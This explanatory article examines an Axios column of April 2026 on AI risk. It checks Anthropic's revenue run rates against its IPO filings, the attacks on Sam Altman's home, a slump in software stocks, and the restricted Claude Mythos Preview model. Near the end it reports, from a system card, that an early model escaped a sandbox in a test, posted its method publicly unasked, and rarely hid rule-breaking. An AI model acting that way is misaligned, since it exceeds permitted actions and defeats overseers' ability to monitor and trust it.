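# Anthropic's revenue growth and Axios's April 2026 warning about falling AI transparency

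## What the Axios column said

"We've been warned" is a column on artificial intelligence (AI) by Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, two of the founders of the American news outlet Axios. It appeared in their *Behind the Curtain* series on April 29, 2026, and began: "Six facts. No hyperbole. All in the past 60 days." The six facts are about the growth of the AI company Anthropic, a model it kept from the public, AI companies' use of AI to write their own software, a fall in what those companies disclose, violence at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, and a slump in software shares. VandeHei and Allen conclude that the growth, power and risk of AI have outpaced public understanding, and that American government and society are not ready for it.

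VandeHei and Allen (2026) emailed a shorter version that day in *Axios AM*. They stated each of the six claims in a line or two, included the conclusion, and referred readers to the website for the evidence. The email contained no revenue figure for Anthropic and no transparency score.

### The companies and their models

Anthropic and OpenAI are San Francisco companies that develop large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose and code. Both make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

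Anthropic's models are called Claude. Its best-known product for programmers is Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software on instruction. According to VentureBeat, Claude Code launched publicly in mid-2025 and had run-rate revenue of more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, typically by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve.

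Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk co-founded the company in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and in the week of the column he was in federal court in Oakland, California, seeking limits on its conversion into a business. OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic until that spring. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue run rate at about $25 billion in April, when Anthropic's passed $30 billion. The gap then widened. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's at $40 billion in August, with the caveat that the two companies may not measure revenue the same way.

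### The six facts and their dates

VandeHei and Allen set themselves a 60-day period ending April 29, so anything before February 28 falls outside it. Two of their numbers come from other people's reports. The transparency scores are from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose; Stanford's yearly AI Index Report repeated them. The $2 trillion figure for software shares matches an estimate by JPMorgan analysts that Edwards (2026) quoted on February 10 in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn't derail the AI bull*.

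| Fact | Evidence in the column | Source and date | Within the 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's growth | Run-rate revenue of $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025 | Company announcement, week of April 6, 2026 | Yes |
| A withheld model | Claude Mythos Preview, open at first to just over 40 organisations | Company announcement, April 2026 | Yes |
| AI building AI | "Pretty much 100%" of code at Anthropic comes from AI | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code, late January 2026 | No |
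| Falling transparency | A drop from 58 to 40 out of 100 | Index scores, December 2025; repeated in Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report | Not the scores |
| Attacks on Altman's home | A firebomb and a gunshot | Police and prosecutors, April 10 and 12, 2026 | Yes |
| Fall in software shares | $2 trillion lost "in 10 weeks" | JPMorgan estimate, public by February 10, 2026; shares fell further into April | Partly |

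Half the list therefore relies on older material. Cherny spoke about a month before the window began. VandeHei and Allen cite other statements alongside his without dating them: Anthropic's slogan "We build Claude with Claude", an OpenAI researcher's remark that he no longer writes code by hand, OpenAI's 2028 target for a fully autonomous AI researcher, and an Anthropic co-founder's forecast that a decision on whether to let AI systems improve themselves will come between 2027 and 2030.

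None of this makes a claim false, and the dates in the table all fall within about five months, which is still quick. But the column's closing lines rely on the timing as well as the facts ("Together, in a 60-day window"), and the impression of six separate shocks in two months is exaggerated.

The column's one-line claims are stronger than the evidence further down, where the wording is narrower and easier to defend. The column calls AI "the fastest-growing product category in world history", but the supporting passage is about a single company and its place in American business. That passage draws on the April article on Anthropic's growth, whose writer looked for a company that had grown as fast from a comparable size, considered Zoom, Snowflake, Google and Standard Oil, and found no match. The search compared companies, not product categories. The column also says that models "are now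 building themselves", but the evidence is that models write code for people who work at AI companies. It says the federal government "requires zero transparency", but the later passage says only that there are no "meaningful requirements to disclose details of how models are trained".

### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes the first attack. Federal prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of a major AI company and threw a Molotov cocktail at the man's home on April 10. He then allegedly went to the company's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with incendiary devices, kerosene and a document that called for killing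 AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. California prosecutors brought a parallel case. His lawyers attribute his conduct to a mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. VandeHei and Allen follow the complaint closely. After saying that prosecutors had charged the man, however, they present the rest as fact, even though he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

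Their account of the second incident is weaker. Early on April 12 someone in a passing car appears to have fired a shot near the house. Shapiro (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* that police said gunfire had hit the house, but that it was unclear whether anyone had aimed at it deliberately. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was a target. Police had arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm but later released them, and prosecutors had filed no formal charges when Metro Weekly (2026) covered the case that month.

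OpenAI's statement had been public for sixteen days when the column appeared. VandeHei and Allen nonetheless count "two attacks in the same week" and write that someone drove by Altman's home "and shot at it". The record supports only one alleged attack and one shooting without a known motive. They offer the two incidents as evidence that resentment of AI "is building fast", but they cite no survey of public opinion.

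They also quote at length from a blog post that Altman published hours after the firebombing. He wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026) reported the same words at the time. The column omits his call to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", which Fortune (2026) reported.

### The fall in software shares

Investors began selling software shares heavily in early 2026 because they feared that customers would use AI to build their own applications more cheaply. The selling sped up after Anthropic launched tools for legal, sales and marketing work. JPMorgan estimated that by early February, software shares had fallen 34% within twelve months, a loss of about $2 trillion from their peak. Their weight in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen from 12.0% to 8.4%.

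According to the column, the same sum disappeared "in 10 weeks". JPMorgan measured the loss from the peak. *Software Stocks, AI Disruption, and the Importance of Diversification* (2026), a client note from the bank Baker Boyer, places that peak in October 2025, so the loss had taken about four months. Edwards had already misstated the period, writing that the sum had vanished in a single week, directly above the JPMorgan passage that measured it from the peak. Ten weeks roughly fits a different period, from late January to the low point in April, when the S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26%, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026).

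VandeHei and Allen also call the loss larger, "relative to the market", than the dot-com bust or the financial crisis of 2008. They do not explain the measure or name a source. JPMorgan had made a narrower claim, that the fall was the deepest in over 30 years *outside a recession*, and Axios's *Is software dead?* (2026) kept that qualification in February. The dot-com bust and the 2008 crisis both came with recessions, so JPMorgan's comparison does not cover them. Baker Boyer also put the 2022 fall in software shares at nearly 40%, compared with nearly 30% for the one then under way.

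Investors caused the loss by selling shares on a forecast that AI agents would hurt software companies' sales, although the column says "AI agents erased $2 trillion". JPMorgan's analysts attributed most of the fall to that worry and some of it to a rush to cut risk. They thought the worst cases were unlikely to arrive within three to six months. Investors were not persuaded at first. On April 9, well within the 60 days, a widely held fund of software shares closed at its lowest since November 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes 'Dashed on the Rocks'* (2026).

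The shares then recovered, and by October 6 the software index was up 5% for the year after its best quarter since 2020. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%. The index slipped again in November's wider sell-off and was slightly down for the year, according to Herbert's *Software Company Shares Survive the AI Retreat* (2026), a Financial Times article that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic. Returns varied widely between companies, with the security company Palo Alto Networks up 89% since January and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, down 58%. For most of the sector, the $2 trillion loss reflected fears that investors later revised, not work that AI had taken over. However, one strategist whom Jose quotes does not expect the real test until the second half of 2027, when more data centres will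 be running.

### What VandeHei and Allen hedge

The column promises no hyperbole but makes a comparison to the dawn of a new Atomic Age. It is more careful about predictions, and VandeHei and Allen class three widely read pieces as modern science fiction. "AI 2027", by a group led by a former OpenAI researcher, ends either with a pro-democracy revolution across the solar system or with AI harvesting human brains. In their view, Matt Shumer mistook skill at writing code for the arrival of an intelligence with real taste in "Something Big Is Happening". Citrini Research's "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" described an economic collapse that neither governments nor markets responded to.

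VandeHei and Allen write that such pieces moved readers, and sometimes markets, because they could be right, but add, "To be clear, they're probably not." They also say that nobody, including the president and the heads of the AI companies, can promise the scenarios are wrong. That is true of most forecasts about a new technology, and it doesn't show how likely the bad outcomes are. The warning does not depend on the three scenarios, since a reader who dismisses them all still has to deal with the six facts.

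Seven months later, in November, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took a firmer tone in *Behind the Curtain*, calling the risks of AI "a today problem, if not a crisis".

### The argument in steps

The column is a list with a conclusion, and its authors never set it out as a formal argument. Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The commercial growth of AI, with Anthropic as the leading case, is without precedent.
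2. A company built a model that it judged too dangerous to release to the public, and only its own choice held the model back.
3. AI now builds AI.
4. Companies disclose less as their models become more capable.
5. Federal law requires no disclosure.

From these five premises, VandeHei and Allen conclude that the growth, power and risk of AI have outpaced the public's understanding, and that government is not ready. The attacks and the share slump are not among the premises because the conclusion does not depend on them. VandeHei and Allen cite them to show that harm has already begun, so the weaknesses in both examples do not affect the premises.

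VandeHei and Allen write that no regulator forced Anthropic to withhold the model and that "[o]thers might not do the same." They do not propose a law to compel other companies, though the need for one is the obvious inference, and instead ask for "better leadership, collaboration and understanding". They returned to the point in September, when Allen (2026), in *Axios AM*, carried another of their joint columns, which described companies racing towards superintelligence "with no required oversight".

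Premises 4 and 5 also don't fully support the conclusion. The score measures what companies publish, and the column gives no evidence about what the public understands. Less disclosure plausibly leaves people knowing less. But most people would not read a technical report on training data, so the effect would have to depend on the researchers, journalists and officials who do.

The column says companies are growing less transparent "as models grow more powerful", which means only that disclosure fell as capability rose. It also quotes Stanford's report, "The most capable models are now the least transparent", which compares models with one another at a single time. Neither sentence mentions revenue, and the column doesn't claim that growth causes secrecy. The suggestion that companies disclose less because they are getting rich comes from the order of the list, which has Anthropic's $30 billion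 at the top and the falling scores a few lines below.

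## What the $30 billion figure measured

Anthropic's revenue was about $8.9 billion in the twelve months to March 31, 2026, the end of the last full quarter before the column. The $30 billion that VandeHei and Allen cite is a run rate, projected from a few recent weeks of sales. Both figures are accurate, and they differ so much because Anthropic was growing fast. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was more than twelve times that of the same quarter in 2025.

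Outsiders could not make that comparison in April, when Anthropic was a private company that announced run rates but published no accounts. On October 26 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. An S-1 is the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the public. The $8.9 billion is the filing's figure of $4.585 billion for 2025, minus $376 million for that year's first quarter, plus $4.731 billion for the first quarter of 2026, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

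### Run rate, revenue, bookings and profit

To calculate its run rate, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, which covers 364 days, and adds 12 times one month of subscription fees. Reuters Breakingviews published this formula in May, citing an unnamed source, as quoted in Willison (2026). According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), the prospectus later confirmed it.

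The formula makes the number very sensitive to a single good month. Willison (2026) repeated an anonymous consultant's story, first published by Axios, about a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. Multiplying that spending by twelve would add $6 billion to the run rate, although the client would presumably not repeat the mistake.

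Annual revenue is what a company records over a year under accounting rules. Bookings are the value of the contracts customers have signed, including services they have yet to use. Anthropic has few signed commitments for its size. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), equal to about two months of sales at July's pace. Roughly 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Most of the $30 billion was therefore a projection of sales that customers had not committed to.

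A run rate doesn't account for costs, so it can't show whether a company is profitable. In the first quarter of 2026, while its run rate was more than tripling, Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion on its operations.

### From $1 billion to $81 billion

VentureBeat traced the run rate back to $87 million in January 2024. Most of the later figures come from Anthropic's own announcements, often about a funding round or a deal for computing power, so the company chose when to publish them.

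| Date | Run-rate revenue | Equivalent per month | How the figure became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $1 billion | $83 million | Press reports |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | $333 million | Press reports |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | $750 million | Company announcement, April 2026 |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | $1.2 billion | Announcement of a funding round |
| March 4, 2026 | Over $19 billion | $1.6 billion | Chief executive's talk to investors |
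| April 6, 2026 | Over $30 billion | $2.5 billion | Announcement of a deal with Google and Broadcom |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | $3.9 billion | Announcement of a funding round |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | $5.4 billion | Documents seen by Bloomberg |
| October 31, 2026 | About $81 billion | $6.8 billion | Amended prospectus |

The July 2025 figure is from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, which also reported that Anthropic had told investors to expect a run rate above $50 billion by the end of July 2026. Anthropic beat that forecast by about $15 billion. Ehsan calculated a run rate of about $71 billion for September 30, so growth slowed to at most 9% over August and September combined. The run rate then grew 14% in October alone.

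### Who was paying

Businesses accounted for most of the growth. In his April article for Axios, VandeHei reported that more than 1,000 companies were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude, twice as many as two months earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers each spent over $1 million in the twelve months to the end of September, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers, as a group, were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

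Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of more than $1.6 billion each.

Journalists and analysts mostly credited tools for programmers for the growth. Axios (2026) wrote in April that revenue had tripled "on the back of its wildly popular coding tools". In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, a PitchBook analyst called Claude Code "the biggest catalyst". VentureBeat attributed Anthropic's growth largely to a single product.

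Claude Code's run rate was just over $2.5 billion in February, about 18% of Anthropic's total at the time. The product had passed $1 billion within six months of its launch in mid-2025, so it probably contributed no more than $1.5 billion of the $5 billion that Anthropic's run rate gained between the end of 2025 and mid-February. Coding as a whole could account for much more, because other companies pay to build Claude into their own programming tools, and those sales don't count as Claude Code.

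### Checking the run rate against the accounts

A run rate of $30 billion a year is $2.5 billion a month, or $7.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic reported only $4.73 billion for the first quarter because the run rate didn't pass $30 billion until April, after the quarter had ended, and monthly revenue was much lower in January and February.

The published run rates are close enough together to estimate the quarter's revenue month by month. Heath (2026) reported in *Anthropic is going to be just fine* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told investors on March 4 that the run rate had passed $19 billion after gaining $6 billion in a month. That puts it at about $13 billion in early February, which mostly reflects January's sales. The $19 billion mostly reflects February's. For March, a straight line between $19 billion on March 4 and $30 billion on April 6 gives about $28 billion at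 the end of the month. Each month's revenue is its run rate multiplied by its share of the days in a year.

| Month | Run rate used | Days | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $13 billion | 31 | $1.10 billion |
| February | $19 billion | 28 | $1.46 billion |
| March | $28 billion | 31 | $2.38 billion |
| Quarter | | 90 | $4.94 billion |

The estimate is about 4% above the reported revenue, a small difference for a calculation that uses rounded announcements from irregular dates. The method leans slightly high because each run rate includes a few days of the following, busier month. The third-quarter estimate is even closer. An average run rate of $68 billion over 92 days would give $17.1 billion, and Anthropic reported $16.96 billion.

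These checks matter because nobody outside the company has verified the run rate. Anthropic states in the prospectus that the figure relies on internal data, is not a forecast and may differ materially from actual revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The run rate can also include payments from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its usage policies. Nolan reported that such customers supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in 2026. Anthropic received that money but may be unwilling or unable to keep the customers.

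Willison noted in May that the writer Ed Zitron had been extremely sceptical of the $30 billion figure. Willison thought the doubters were wrong, because Anthropic had published the numbers while raising money, when lying to investors would be securities fraud, and because a prospectus would soon reveal any made-up figures. The accounts support his view that the sales were real. They can't show whether a few weeks' sales are a good guide to a year's, which is a reasonable doubt about any run rate.

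VentureBeat mistakenly compared Anthropic's run rate with the actual annual revenue of large listed companies. It calculated that $30 billion exceeded the past year's revenue of all but about 130 companies in the S&P 500, and wrote that Anthropic had done in under three years what took the software company Salesforce about twenty. Salesforce had actually collected $30 billion in a year, while Anthropic had collected $8.9 billion, although VentureBeat did point out the difference in its notes to the comparison. Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months then rose to $19.7 billion at the end of June and $35.3 billion at the end of September, so it passed $30 billion in actual annual revenue during the summer.

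### Amodei's "80x"

At a developer conference on May 6, Amodei gave a more dramatic figure for the growth. He said Anthropic had planned for its business to grow tenfold in a year, "and yet we saw 80x." Fortune's headline was *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) specified in the article's first sentence that Amodei meant growth "on an annualized basis".

Annualising a quarter's growth means assuming that the same growth rate continues for four quarters. A company that triples in a quarter would, at that pace, be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as large after a year. Anthropic's run rate roughly tripled in one quarter, from about $9 billion at the end of December to about $28 billion at the end of March.

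The result depends heavily on the measure used, because raising a number to the fourth power magnifies differences. Anthropic's revenue for the last quarter of 2025 was about $2.04 billion, calculated by subtracting the first three quarters from the year's total. Revenue in the next quarter was 2.32 times as large, and 2.32 to the fourth power is about 29. "80x" and "29x" are therefore both correct for the same three months. The 80x figure is higher because it compares run rates from the final weeks of each quarter, while the 29x figure compares revenue for whole quarters.

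Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, nine times its level at the start of the year. Growing 80-fold would have taken it to $720 billion by December. Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. Growth was therefore fairly close to the tenfold increase Amodei had planned for. But the company had not planned for so much of it to come in the first half of the year, before enough new computing power was available. Amodei gave "80x" as the reason for the company's computing shortage.

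### Gross and net accounting

Many customers buy Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense under gross accounting, or $80 of revenue and no such expense under net accounting. Its profit is the same under both methods.

Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* reported that Anthropic uses the gross method, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales made through partners such as Microsoft. The choice depends on whether the company is the principal in a sale or an agent for someone else. A principal controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies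 with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

Within a week of the $30 billion announcement, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote to employees that Anthropic used "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is" and overstated its run rate by about $8 billion, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and both companies were preparing to sell shares, but her complaint was about a real difference in accounting method. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* observed that private companies explain such figures so poorly that the figures are easy to attack.

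A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net accounting would lower the company's figure by much less, about 6% to 10%. The difference determines which company was ahead in April, when OpenAI's run rate was about $25 billion. Dresser's correction would have put Anthropic behind at $22 billion, while the smaller one would have put it ahead at $27 billion to $28 billion. By August, Anthropic would have led under either correction, by about $19 billion after a 10% cut and by several billion after a cut as large as Dresser's.

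Neither estimate came from a neutral party, but the prospectus allows a rough test of both. Nolan reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud companies' marketplaces. If net accounting removes 6% to 10% of all revenue, the cloud companies must keep roughly 12% to 20% of the sales they handle. Dresser's estimate of $8 billion is 27% of $30 billion, so they would have to keep more than half of those sales. That is a very large cut for a reseller, so the lower estimate is easier to believe, although the share of sales going through partners may have been different in April.

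The reported revenue also indicates that Anthropic used the same method for its announcements and its accounts. If the run rates had been gross and the accounts net, with a gap as large as Dresser alleged, first-quarter revenue would have been about $3.6 billion instead of $4.73 billion.

Whether revenue is counted gross or net makes little difference to the column's argument. VandeHei and Allen were writing about growth, and taking the same percentage off both $9 billion and $30 billion leaves the growth rate unchanged. Gross accounting could exaggerate that rate only if partners' share of sales rose sharply in those three months.

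### What the prospectus and the listing showed

Anthropic first sold its products in 2023, when it had revenue of $41 million. Revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. American rules require independent auditors to examine the annual accounts in a prospectus, so the 2025 figure is more reliable than the unaudited quarterly results for 2026. Anthropic added the third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2.

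| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | Loss of $1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million |

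The column appeared in the middle of the fastest six months in the company's history as a large business. Growth fell back to 47% in the third quarter, almost the same rate as in the last quarter of 2025. That is still remarkable for a company of this size, but annualised by Amodei's method it gives less than fivefold growth in a year. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) found a sign of pressure on prices, since price reductions and discounts had taken about $600 million off revenue compared with the second quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, blamed the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models were less competitive in practical use, and predicted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that growth would pick up again. The October run rate suggests that he was right. Anthropic itself warned investors that its run-rate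 growth would slow, possibly sharply.

Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on which accounting measure is used. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $94 billion of that loss was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. Anthropic had raised money partly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As investors valued the company more highly, those future shares became worth more, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though Anthropic paid nothing out.

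Operating results exclude that charge, and on this measure Anthropic lost about $1.26 billion over the nine months. Only the second quarter was profitable, and it beat the company's forecast, which The Next Web had reported as $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit. The third-quarter loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

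Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable, partly because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. But cash flow excludes the cost of paying employees in shares, which was $2.2 billion in the same period. Anthropic's own adjusted operating margin, which excludes both that cost and the donations, was minus 13% in the first quarter, 19% in the second and 15% in the third. The business seems to have been close to breaking even while growing very fast.

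The larger risk is Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, which came to $900.9 billion by November. Most of that is due over many years, but about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, twice Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Its run rate of $81 billion would cover that bill but leave little for salaries and other costs, so the company needs its recent sales to last and keep growing. If they don't, it can draw on cash, short-term investments and available credit, which Nolan put at $146.6 billion.

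Investors accepted the risk. Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share during a sell-off in AI shares, valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion some had suggested weeks before, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. The range was unchanged in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17. Demand then pushed the price above the range. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

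### The fastest-growing company in American history?

VandeHei and Allen's claim that no American company has ever grown faster is based on VandeHei's search, in his April article, for a company "that has scaled organic revenue this quickly at this level". He did not list the companies he examined or explain how he searched.

The claim has three conditions. Growth must be organic, meaning it comes from selling more rather than buying other companies. It must start from a substantial base, since a company with almost no sales can multiply them many times over by signing a few customers. The third is less explicit. VandeHei noted that many of America's biggest companies grew through acquisitions or government contracts, whereas at Anthropic "customers [are] lining up to buy".

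He discussed four companies besides OpenAI:

- Zoom, the video-call company, roughly quadrupled its revenue during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- Snowflake, which sells data software, had a run rate of more than $400 million and was growing by over 100% a year when it went public. It took a decade to reach $1 billion.
- Google's revenue rose from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, after it began selling advertisements beside search results.
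- Standard Oil had near-monopoly control of its industry by 1904, after 34 years.

Standard Oil does not belong in the comparison. VandeHei gives no revenue for it, only the time it took to dominate a market. It also fails his own first condition, because he says it gained that dominance through secret deals with railways and by buying competitors who had little choice.

The comparison with Google has a different problem, which is that it sets projected sales against revenue actually earned. VandeHei wrote that Anthropic had "covered nearly four times more ground in a single quarter" than Google did in three years. He was comparing the $21 billion rise in Anthropic's run rate with the $5.6 billion rise in Google's annual revenue. Multiplying Anthropic's reported revenue for each of the two quarters by four gives a rise of about $10.8 billion, not quite twice Google's.

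The annual accounts published since then allow a fairer comparison, and they still show Anthropic growing much faster than Google. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, almost the same as Google's in 2002. Google's revenue grew fifteenfold over the next three years, while Anthropic's grew twelvefold in one. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 86 times that of all of 2024. Even if sales only stay at October's level for the rest of the year, its 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion, nearly twelve times that of 2025. Both annual increases are far larger than Zoom's in its best year.

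Moderna, the American vaccine company, is a harder case, which VandeHei does not mention. Its revenue rose from $803 million in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, according to its annual report. That is a 23-fold increase, about twice Anthropic's multiple in 2025, and from a base twice as large. Both Moderna figures are annual revenue rather than run rates.

Moderna's growth was organic, and the size of its starting revenue can't exclude it from the comparison, since VandeHei accepts Google as a rival with a starting revenue of about $400 million. Only the condition about government contracts excludes it. Almost all of Moderna's 2021 revenue came from its COVID-19 vaccine, which it sold mainly to governments that had ordered doses in advance during an emergency.

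The condition is sensible because purchases of one product by a few governments in a pandemic are weaker evidence of lasting demand than monthly payments for a service by thousands of businesses. But it is a judgement about which kinds of growth should count, and readers who only want to know which company's revenue grew fastest have no reason to accept it. Moderna's revenue grew by a larger percentage in a single year, but Anthropic's grew by more in dollars. Anthropic's revenue was $28.7 billion higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025, while Moderna's rose by $17.7 billion in its record year.

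The column's first premise therefore holds in a narrower form. No one has identified an American company that grew faster than Anthropic by selling to private customers, starting from a base of hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

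## The model Anthropic withheld from the public

On April 7, 2026, a day after announcing its $30 billion run rate, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to put on general sale. The model was so good at breaking into software that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. This restriction is the second premise of the column's argument. Independent tests support much of Anthropic's reasoning for it, but the restriction was narrower than the word "withheld" suggests, and a public model of the same class came out six weeks after the column.

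Some of the news had leaked two weeks earlier, when Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post about the model through a misconfigured website system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

### Project Glasswing

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. The most dangerous vulnerabilities are "zero-days", which the software's developers don't know about and so haven't fixed. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another had been in a piece of video software for 16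 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Outsiders could check few of these claims in April. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work on security at Anthropic, wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and that describing the unfixed ones would help attackers. They published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, so once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the document existed in April.

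The claim of "thousands" also relies on the model's own ratings of each flaw's severity. Contractors reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic's practice was to send the most severe reports for review, so those 198 may not be typical of the rest.

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. VandeHei and Allen's figure of "40+ organizations" leaves out the launch partners, and the total was just over 50. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers maintain code that much of the internet relies on.

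Anthropic withheld the model to give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated software-testing tools did, but they thought attackers could gain the advantage in the short run if AI companies released such models carelessly. A head start of a few months might matter because the model found flaws far faster than people could fix them, as the share fixed so far shows.

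### Four meanings of "withheld"

A reader could take "withheld" to mean four different things, and only one of them was true of Mythos Preview.

| Possible meaning | True in April 2026? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Not sold to the public | Yes | Only selected organisations had access, for cybersecurity work |
| Not used inside the company | No | Anthropic's staff had used it since February 24 |
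| Not documented | No | Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages |
| Not shown to government | No | Government organisations tested it, and Anthropic discussed it with US officials |

Anthropic's staff had the model for six weeks before the announcement. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before allowing wide internal use, for the first time. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and appeared to hide it. Anthropic saw no clear case of such concealment in the final version. Keeping a model from the public doesn't address risks of this kind, because they arise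 wherever the model is running.

Although Anthropic withheld the model, it published these incidents in a system card, its first for a model that it was not selling generally. The card describes the model's behaviour and testing in detail but covers the training data in a few general sentences. They mention public internet text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models, but give no quantities and name no datasets. When Anthropic released the next models of this class in June, it still had not disclosed their size, design, training data or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

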